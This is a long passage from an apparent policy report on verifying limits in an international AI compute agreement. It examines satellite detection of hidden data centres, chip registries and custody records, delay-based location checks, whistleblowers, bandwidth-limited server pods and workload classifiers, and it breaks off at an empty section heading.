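Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. For each task, they ask how small a facility can get before the available methods stop working, a size they call the "enforcement breaking point". They conclude that the search for hidden chips would reach this point first.

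The argument rests largely on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it needs cooling equipment normally seen on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Smaller AI sites can use cooling equipment that attracts no attention.

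| H100-class chips | Approximate power | Likely cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts and doubtful below that. They round the power draw to one kilowatt per chip, which puts the limit at about 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart's figure of 1.3 kilowatts would put it nearer 7,700 H100s.

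The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from one image classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that four misses by one program cannot establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may do much better. But the classifier only had to recognise data centres in a sample, whereas a treaty's verifiers would have to search whole countries and deal with false alarms.

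The limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could hide even facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes.

Whether this matters depends on what an agreement bans. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements with a numerical ban on large training runs. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, and the others set it at 10^25 and 10^24. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second would do about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so reaching these limits in that time would take about 320,000, 3,200 and 320 H100s respectively. Satellites would have a good chance of finding a single site with 320,000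 chips, but a state could split the run among 64 sites of 5,000 chips if it could make training work across distant sites. Satellites would probably miss the sites needed to break the two lower limits.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and identified the companies that owned 15.7 million (78%). These totals appear to be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at about a quarter of the world's total.

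The 15% figure is a poor guide to how many data centres can be found. It dates from November 2025, when the project was new and had looked only for large sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes 13 sites at launch, all in the United States. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the project covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. This rise suggests that the earlier figure was low mostly because a small team had searched little of the world.

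The remaining sites may be harder to find. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that some data centres are so obscure that no news report or database mentions them, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. Clymer's classifier began to fail at 10 megawatts, so a site below 100 megawatts can be easy to recognise in a photograph and still go unnoticed because nobody has looked at the right one.

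The 78% figure concerns ownership, which is much easier to establish than location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that analysts use company accounts, press reports and industry estimates to work out who owns the chips that manufacturers have sold. Five American companies own over 70% of the total, so a few companies' accounts cover most of it. A regulator could ask these companies where their chips are. A rival government would learn less from the figure, because the state it suspects could order a company to move chips or misreport them.

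Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not traced to a company, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them known smaller firms. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace much of this, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is too high to be reassuring, since a million H100-equivalents could fill 100 sites of 10,000 each. Epoch AI's estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into the country in 2024.

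### Why the search gets harder each year

Satellites and sensors will improve, but the target is shrinking quickly. On top of the threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. If a forbidden model needed a 100-megawatt data centre at the start of an agreement, the power needed in megawatts after t years would be

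100 / 4.8^t

This would fall to 21 megawatts after one year and 4 after two, dropping below the 10-megawatt limit after about 18 months. If the agreement kept new chips out of secret sites, only the algorithms would improve, and it would take about 25 months to drop below the limit.

So a method that was ready on the first day could stop working before some of the slower tools arrived. More groups could also afford to commit a violation, and more buildings might contain one. AI systems that automate research could make algorithms improve faster, while a ban on some kinds of research might slow that improvement.

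Scher and Thiergart describe how better algorithms also benefit the developers with the most compute, who may therefore stay ahead of anyone with a small hidden site. If an agreement covers only the most capable models at any given time, monitoring the largest owners of compute may be enough. Their lead would offer little protection under a freeze, however, because law-abiding developers would stop advancing while a secret project caught up.

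Tracking chips from the factory would leave fewer hidden chips to find, which strengthens the case for it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking worked, the search would have to find only the chips that a state had hidden before the agreement began, and those would gradually wear out. The initial search would still have to be thorough, because any cluster it missed could still be used to break the rules.

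### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Staff at an undeclared data centre know what it is for, even if the building looks ordinary from above. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They consider these three the most ready because they need no new or complex technology. The other three depend on secure chips or monitoring devices that are not yet ready. Their scheme uses satellite images only as a supplement.

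Human sources can also reveal more than photographs can. An engineer might know that the operator has falsified a declaration, run secret jobs on declared chips, or built a second site. Human sources can therefore help with all four checks an agreement needs.

A whistleblower programme would give staff a secret way to report violations and protect them afterwards. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum and building reporting channels that work even under intense state surveillance. Baker and colleagues would keep reports narrow and non-public, so an engineer could expose a violation without publishing the company's secrets.

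Inspectors would interview staff about compliance and look for contradictions between their accounts. Scher and Thiergart want these interviews held in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety, since few people would accuse their government in front of its officials. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent. They could recruit spies, break into computer networks, or check whether any of the relatively few people with the right expertise had joined a secret project. But other countries may have no way to check an accusation based on secret sources. Inspectors could settle it only if the agreement let them visit undeclared sites at short notice.

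Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, although they are less sure about cases where dangerous work needs little compute. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three personnel-based layers would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie.

A simple model shows how much these conditions matter. If n people know about a violation and each has an independent chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

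1 − (1 − p)^n

If 500 people know about a site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. It falls to 39% if only 50 people know, or if all 500 know but each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting. A state can reduce both the number who know and each person's chance of reporting by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and telling most of them a cover story. Falling compute requirements also weaken this method because they allow smaller sites, which need fewer staff.

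Combining methods would help. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding a site and its staff had a 39% chance of exposing it, the two together would succeed about 70% of the time, provided their failures were independent. They may not be, because a state that disguises a building will probably also choose its staff carefully.

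## Tracking chips and checking their location

Following a chip from the factory to its data centre should be easier than finding it after someone has hidden it. American officials already have reason to track chips, because smugglers have moved AI chips to countries that cannot legally buy them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A researcher told the magazine that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Most work on tracking chips has therefore focused on smugglers, who are much weaker adversaries than a rival state.

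### Registries and custody records

In a chip registry, owners tell a central regulator which chips they have and where they are, and buyer and seller must update the entry when a chip is transferred. Scher and Thiergart grade a registry "high" and estimate that it would take under a year, since it needs a database and a legal duty to report but no new technology.

The entries are only claims, so the regulator also needs custody records. A factory makes and tests the chips, a packaging plant joins the working ones to memory, and other firms build them into servers and ship them. At each handover, the sender and the receiver would both record the chips' identifiers. If a chip left one firm and never reached the next, the two records would disagree.

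The weakest point may be the factory, where a chip has no record yet. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 chips on each and reports that 70% of the chips work, so it should ship 420,000. If 75% actually work, it can divert 30,000 chips without leaving a gap in the records. To catch this, inspectors would have to watch the testing and count the rejects. They could also compare the factory's output with deliveries of memory, since 30,000 secret chips would need 180,000 memory stacks if each chip uses six.

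Such checks are practical because few companies are involved. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make their high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make leading AI chips. They think inspectors could be working there in under a year, using cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. Tracking raw materials and components would take one to three years, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

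Koopmanschap and Barten expect this regime to work because governments could halt production at the few plants involved if tracking failed. They also think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. Building one will become easier as forbidden models need less compute, but the factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Even so, the records would have to be very complete. If factories shipped 10 million H100-equivalents a year and 0.1% went missing, that would be enough for a cluster of 10,000, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Manufacturers' sales records would help to locate chips sold before the registry opened, but a manufacturer may know only the first buyer.

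The supply chain may also become less concentrated. Tang and Tran (2026) found in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the American decision to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China did not appear to be changing China's push to produce its own AI technology. The more chips China makes, the more a treaty will depend on inspectors in Chinese factories. China would also want assurance about TSMC's production, which could mean sending Chinese inspectors to Taiwan. Ansari warns that the supply chain may stay concentrated enough for hardware controls to work only for about as long as it takes to develop the slower tools.

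### Measuring distance by delay

A registry records where a chip should be. A verifier could check this remotely by getting a GPS position from the chip or by timing a signal. Signal timing is harder to fake than GPS, which researchers have faked with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals are also too weak to reach most data centres.

The verifier sets up a server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. If the round trip took time t and signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the landmark satisfies

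d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre.

A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to how far away the chip could be, given the speed of signals in fibre. A verifier can therefore use a fast reply to confirm that a chip is outside a forbidden country, but can only treat a chip that replies slowly as suspicious.

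*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), illustrates this with measured delays to a landmark in Osaka. The table adds the limit set by the speed of light.

| Chip's true location | One-way delay | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

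Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the Tokyo chip passes if the test assumes signals travel at fibre speed, but narrowly fails if it assumes light speed. Light speed is the safer assumption because a determined smuggler might use a radio or laser link that is faster than fibre, but no link can be faster than light. However, when IAPS tried the stricter limit on real delays, it seemed likely to fail correctly located chips often, perhaps more than half the time.

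More landmarks would help, because a server in Tokyo would get much faster replies from the Tokyo chip and allow a much tighter limit. IAPS suggests several landmarks each for regions far from restricted countries, such as South America and Africa, and one for each major city or subregion in places such as East Asia, or several dozen in total at most. At IAPS's tentative prices, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 to install and run for three years, which fits its overall estimate of under $1 million.

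### Why the estimates differ

Brass and Aarne thought in 2024 that a software version was feasible in the near future, because Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contained security processors that a firmware update could probably use. Scher and Thiergart, also in 2024, estimated two to four years. The two pairs agreed on the physics and mostly on the method, but had different adversaries in mind.

IAPS describes three kinds of adversary. Some spend little on cheating and badly want to avoid discovery, some spend more but still want to stay hidden, and some spend heavily and don't care whether they are caught. It associates the last kind with treaty verification and says such cases need provably secure hardware or software. Its cheap, near-term system is for enforcing export controls, and is useful even if it only catches some smugglers and raises costs for the rest. Scher and Thiergart's estimate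 is for a system that the most capable states could not defeat.

Protecting the secret key accounts for most of the extra development time. Suppose a state moves a chip to Shanghai, extracts its key and copies the key to an ordinary computer in Tokyo. The computer will answer every challenge correctly and on time, so more precise timing would not reveal the move. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but if it is not secure enough, location checks will require new chips or a retrofit.

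A software flaw that exposed the keys would be much worse than a laboratory attack on one chip at a time, because the flaw could expose the keys of every chip of the same model.

An adversary can also manipulate the timing. Ordinary traffic from Shanghai takes 24 milliseconds to reach Osaka, but a direct private fibre could cut that to about 7. A regulator who accepted any chip that answered within 10 milliseconds could then wrongly accept one in Shanghai. The physical limit would still hold, since a 7-millisecond delay allows a distance of 1,400 km. Systems that try to pinpoint a chip are easier to mislead than those that only rule places out. IAPS cites one study in which attackers shifted a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km by adding delays, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another study it cites, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the position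 by about 700 km.

Later work supports using delay checks against smugglers, with reservations. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends combining them with physical inspections to follow up leads. CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and says the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. Besides the servers, the checks require someone to know where each chip should be, even after several resales, and CSET wants a single body to have that responsibility.

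### Software and law at the end of 2026

Nvidia has a working product, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Nvidia made the tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips). They must use it to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits. The rule does not cover other kinds of customer, including shell companies that buy servers to smuggle them.

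Nvidia was slow to accept that its chips were being smuggled. ChinaTechNews's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts two statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, but on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

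The industry has also disputed whether mandatory tracking is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said privately, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026). The public release of Fleet Intelligence weakens the industry's objection, at least for basic location checks.

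The mandates come from the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had diverted the chip, using techniques that were feasible when the act became law. Delay checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare for them.

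In early December 2026 the act was close to passing but not yet law. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that negotiators had added it to the annual defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. According to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers.

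Critics doubt that the act will achieve much. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new security weaknesses and burden American firms, and prefers stricter vetting of customers and resellers. Supporters reply that the act does not require a way to disable chips remotely, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause ruling out any requirement for a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause should reassure buyers, but it also means that the act could reveal that a chip had been smuggled without stopping it from working.

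BIS had already experimented with location checks as a condition of export. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an authorisation for foreign data centres that required applicants to be able to show their chips had stayed in the approved country, and named delay checks as one way to do so. The authorisation was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Commerce Department said that May that it would rescind the rule, so the idea now remains mainly in the pending act and in Nvidia's own rules.

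### From smugglers to rival states

A tool that is good enough to catch smugglers could support a treaty, but a rival state could not rely on it alone.

| | Catching smugglers | Checking a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must show | The chip is outside a forbidden country | The chip is in its declared building |
| Likely adversary | Traders and shell companies | A government with laboratories and its own networks |
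| Who could run the landmarks | The chip maker or the exporting government | A body that both sides trust |
| Chips without an internet connection | Auditors can visit | May include the most sensitive sites |

Precision is a problem even if the key is safe. Moving a chip from a declared data centre to a secret one 50 km away adds only half a millisecond to the round trip in fibre, which normal variation in internet traffic could hide. IAPS reports that the best methods have a median error below 10 km, but they need excellent landmark coverage, and 10 km is too coarse to distinguish buildings in the same city. A verifier would want landmarks close to the chips, but those would be on the territory of the state it suspects, which could tamper with them.

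Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which chips regularly check that their neighbours are still there. This could reveal that a few chips had been removed from a cluster, but a state could avoid detection by moving the whole cluster together.

The American measures are also one-sided. The Chip Security Act would cover chips sent abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about data centres in the United States. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust Nvidia's software, and the software would not cover chips that Chinese companies make.

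Delay checks would be more useful to rivals that shared an interest in keeping chips out of countries that had not joined their agreement. The adversary would again usually be a smuggler, and knowing which country a chip was in would often be enough. The United States and China could agree to such checks with something close to today's software, if they could also agree on who would run the servers.

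### Counting chips instead

Inspectors who count chips and install cameras can do most of what a treaty would need location checks for. They can confirm that a chip is in a particular room, even if it is offline. Their cameras would also deter anyone from opening a chip to extract its key. Delay checks would therefore add little at a site that already has inspectors, except as a warning if the cameras failed.

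Relying on inspectors is expensive when chips are scattered. Suppose two million chips sit in 20,000 server rooms of 100 each. If each team inspected one room a day, 250 days a year, visiting every room once a year would take 80 teams. Landmarks could challenge every chip daily by sending a total of about 23 challenges a second. CSET also finds that delay checks are cheaper than inspections and cope better as the number of chips grows. Without delay checks, governments would have to move chips into fewer buildings or accept long gaps between visits.

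Inspections also reveal more than delay checks, which show a chip's approximate position. An inspector learns the building's layout and how many chips it holds, so a government might accept delay checks at a military site but refuse inspections.

Chips are even harder to track in transit. Cameras record them leaving the factory and arriving at the data centre, but not what happens on the way. The chips are switched off, so they cannot respond to landmark servers either. Inspectors can seal the crates and compare the number of chips sent with the number received, but they would discover a theft only when a crate failed to arrive or someone opened it.

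## Distinguishing training from other uses without reading code

Verifiers who have counted the chips in a data centre still don't know what the chips are computing. They could find out by reading the code, but that would also expose some of the prover's most sensitive secrets. They could instead use the physical differences between training a large model and running a finished one. For example, they could slow the connections between chips until large training runs became impractical, or measure electricity use and network traffic to infer what the chips are doing.

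### Why training needs fast links

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train a large model quickly, a developer divides thousands of chips into groups, gives each group a full copy of the model, and has each copy process different text. In each step, every group computes its own list of proposed changes to the weights, known as gradients. The groups have to average their lists before the next step to keep the copies identical. Each list has one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model.

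Groups of chips that run a finished model have nothing to average with each other. Each group answers its own users, and only text goes in and out. The chips within a group still need fast links to each other, because a large model does not fit on one chip.

Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing data centres into "pods" of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. Each pod could still serve text to users almost normally, but the slow links would prevent a hundred pods from efficiently training one model. Inspectors could check this by looking at the cables and network equipment, and cameras could confirm that nobody changed the wiring between visits.

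### A worked limit

Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta with 405 billion weights, to show how low the limit would have to be. Meta did most of the training in groups of 128 H100s, and each step took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, every group had to send and receive about 812 GB per step, or 131 GB per second in each direction.

Running the model takes much less bandwidth than training it. Meta reported that 16 chips could process about 5,000 tokens of input a second, which scales up to 40,000 tokens a second for a pod of 128. Each token in the model's vocabulary takes 17 bits to identify, so the pod would need to receive about 85 KB per second. It would send only about 17 KB per second, because models generate tokens more slowly than they process input.

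The example assumes that a state trying to cheat would cut the data sent between groups by exchanging updates once every 100 steps instead of after each one, and by compressing each update 100-fold. That leaves 8.12 GB to send every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second. The two reductions come from separate experiments, mostly on small models, and Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment a large source of error.

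| Activity of a 128-chip pod | Data rate in one direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Training with both savings | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) |
| Reading users' text | 85 KB/s |
| Writing replies | 17 KB/s |

At the proposed limit, sending each compressed update would take 18 hours instead of 620 seconds, so training would take about 105 times as long.

A general formula shows what a cheating state could change. Suppose a model has N weights, the groups exchange b bytes per weight, and they process G tokens between exchanges. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token. If all the chips together perform C FLOP per second, the groups have 6NG/C seconds to send bN bytes, so each group needs a data rate of

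b × C / (6 × G)

The model's size cancels out, so training a smaller model would not help the state. It could compress updates further (a smaller b), exchange them less often (a larger G), or accept a slower run (a smaller C). With the two savings in the example, a rate of 125 KB per second supports a combined speed equal to about 160 H100s, however many pods the state connects.

At that speed, a year of training would come to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about twice the lowest of the four treaty limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list, 10^24 FLOP, and a fifth of the next lowest. A single pod of 128 H100s could reach about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year without using its external link, so an agreement with the lowest limit would need smaller pods.

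Another way to divide the work is pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a few layers of one very deep model and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. These results are much smaller than a full set of gradients, but still much larger than the text itself. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a pipeline designed to save bandwidth could process 12.5 tokens a second at the proposed limit. Even if its bandwidth use were cut another 100-fold, it would process only 1,250 tokens a second, about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

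### Installing and supervising the slow links

At 125 KB per second, loading Llama's weights into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore give each pod a physical switch that allows an occasional fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, the weights would load in about 16 seconds.

Inspectors would have to keep these periods short, because the pods could use them to train together. One hour of fast connection every 48 hours would allow full-speed training 2% of the time, about twice as much training as the slow links allow. Letting data flow into the pods but not out would reduce this risk.

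The slow cable must also be the pod's only connection. A hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone, about 500 megabits per second, might let a pod join a training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals.

They grade the approach "high" and estimate that it would take one to two years if governments use network equipment and inspection, though they put one version at under a year. Most parts already exist. The main new item is equipment that switches between speeds in a way inspectors can verify. Until it is ready, technicians could plug and unplug cables under supervision. Building the same restriction into chips is graded "medium" and would take three to five years, because new chips would have to replace the old ones.

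The faster option is also easier to reverse, while limits built into the chips would last longer. Governments could relax the cable limit if they came to think some large training runs were safe, but a state that left the agreement could just as easily restore its fast cables.

The slow links would have little effect on text but would greatly delay other media. A one-megabyte image would take eight seconds to leave the pod, and no other reply could go out during that time. Scher and Thiergart are unsure how to solve this, but they suggest one option, which is to restrict many pods to text and let certain others handle images and video under closer oversight.

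### Training over slow connections in 2025 and 2026

The limit will work only if developers can't train with much less communication than the example assumes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two groups trying to reduce communication: large companies that want to combine distant data centres, and communities that want to pool their chips over the internet.

Much of their work builds on DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains alone for many steps and then shares only the net change in its weights. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reported results similar to those of ordinary training while using 400 times less bandwidth, partly by rounding the changes to four bits per number.

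*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version in which groups no longer wait for each other. It matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. One run combined two generations of Google's chips, which would help a state whose hidden stock was a mixture of old chip models. Google DeepMind (2026) then trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States.

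Developers have also trained larger models over ordinary internet connections. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model with up to 20 participants at a time, each using at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. The participants shared updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. Each 20-minute round of training needed only 70 seconds of communication. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, needed 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of training, though its model was one-seventh the size.

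*Agora* (2026) used pipeline parallelism instead. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most using consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, an average of about 145,000 tokens a second.

| Training run | Weights | Where the chips were | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2,000–5,000 Mb/s |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 20 participants | Up to 110 Mb/s out, 500 Mb/s in |
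| Agora | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors | Internet connections |

Google DeepMind's and Covenant-72B's connections were at least 100 times as fast as the proposed 1 Mb/s limit. Covenant-72B's links were idle for most of each round, so slower links might have worked if data had been sent more steadily. But by the formula above, a run with thousands of chips would need much faster links than one with about 160, unless it exchanged updates less often.

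DiLoCo loses a lot of time to communication even at speeds well above the limit. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found that chips spent 53% of their time computing at 200 Mb/s and 36% at 100 Mb/s, and that sending updates during later training steps barely helped. If communication time is inversely proportional to connection speed, chips at 1 Mb/s would spend about 0.6% of their time computing, although heavier compression would recover some of the loss.

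The published results therefore remain within Scher and Thiergart's 2024 allowance. Covenant-72B compressed its updates more than they assumed but exchanged them more than three times as often. To avoid any slowdown at 125 KB per second, a state would have to reduce the traffic of ordinary training about a million-fold, and Scher and Thiergart had already assumed a 10,000-fold reduction. For conventional training on existing text, the margin still holds against known methods, but a state could have better unpublished ones.

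Faster inference could also shrink the margin. If a model needed a tenth as much computing per token, each pod could handle about ten times as many tokens and would need about 850 KB per second. Raising the limit tenfold to allow this would cut the slowdown for training from 105-fold to about 10-fold. Smaller pods or compressed text could avoid some of this, but regulators would have to review the limit whenever models changed.

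Distributed training is a more immediate problem for efforts to find hidden data centres. A state that splits a run among small secret sites can choose its own connections, and the recent results suggest that ordinary connections may be enough. Scher and Thiergart consider a run split among 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, and think a state would accept a 30% higher cost for secrecy.

The largest training runs over the internet are still fairly small. Covenant-72B used roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the strictest proposed treaty limit. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that such training was growing about 20-fold a year and was technically feasible at the scale of the leading models, but that independent developers were unlikely to gather that much compute this decade. That last finding is less reassuring for states, which may already own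 the chips.

Companies have less reason than a cheating state to spread out their chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. A large run across many small sites might therefore look suspicious in itself, if verifiers could detect it.

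### When training consists mostly of inference

The limit is much weaker if most of a training run consists of inference. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart warned that developers might come to use most of their training compute to generate text with some models and train others on it. Reinforcement learning is similar. A model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Pods can generate the attempts separately, so they don't need fast links to one another for this work.

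Suppose a share s of a run's computing is inference that continues at full speed, and the slow links make the rest take 100 times as long. The whole run would then take

s + 100 × (1 − s)

times as long as before. This is 100 times with no inference, about 50 times if half the computing is inference, 11 times at 90% and only twice as long at 99%.

The operator could avoid even that delay by adjusting the weights in a single pod. If weight updates made up 1% of the computation in a run on 12,800 chips, one pod of 128 chips could handle all of them using its fast internal links. The other pods would have to send their text to that pod over its slow external connection, but text compresses well and the operator would probably discard most of it.

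Sending the new weights back to the other pods would be harder. Even compressed 100-fold, an update for a model the size of Llama would take 18 hours to arrive. That delay would hinder reinforcement learning that needs fresh weights every few minutes, but not a project in which a fixed model writes training text for a new one.

Slow links are therefore good evidence against large training runs on existing text, but poor evidence against training that consists mostly of inference. An agreement that covers the second kind would also need rules about what text models generate and where it goes, and inspectors cannot check compliance with those rules by looking at cables.

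### Classifying work by power and network traffic

Verifiers could monitor the chips from outside instead of restricting them. Training tends to use chips more intensively than inference does and to send more data between them. A program can learn these patterns from labelled examples and then classify new workloads without access to the code.

Classifiers that don't read code can distinguish training from other uses well when nobody is trying to hide anything. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy each chip was. However, such classifiers are less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers, and no one has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

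Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 jobs, one of which is forbidden, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of jobs of either kind. The classifier would probably flag the forbidden job, but also about 50 permitted ones. Power readings alone would be even less reliable, since climate simulations and financial models can also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study that measured how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

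A determined state could disguise most of the usual signals, as Scher and Thiergart explain:

| Signal | What training usually looks like | Possible disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Chip use and power draw | Higher than in inference | Train more slowly |
| Sudden changes | Thousands of chips start or pause together | Add servers to the job gradually |
| Size of the job | Thousands of chips for many days | Split it into small jobs |
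| Numerical precision | Sometimes higher than in inference | Train at low precision |

Some of these signals can be very large. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the data centre's power use jumped or fell by tens of megawatts in an instant. But a state could smooth out such jumps with a small loss of speed.

Disguising how hard the chips are working would slow training more. If training normally used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference used 20%, a state could halve the speed of its training to match. The run would take twice as long or need twice as many chips, which a government might well accept. Slow links could make the same run take about 100 times as long, so they are much harder to defeat than a classifier that only observes.

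One proposal combines restriction with observation. When a model answers a question, data passes through its layers in one direction, but training also sends gradients backwards. An operator could put successive layers on separate sets of chips and connect them with equipment that passes data only one way. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need custom network equipment, and are unsure how easily a state could get round it.

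### Baselines recorded under temporary code access

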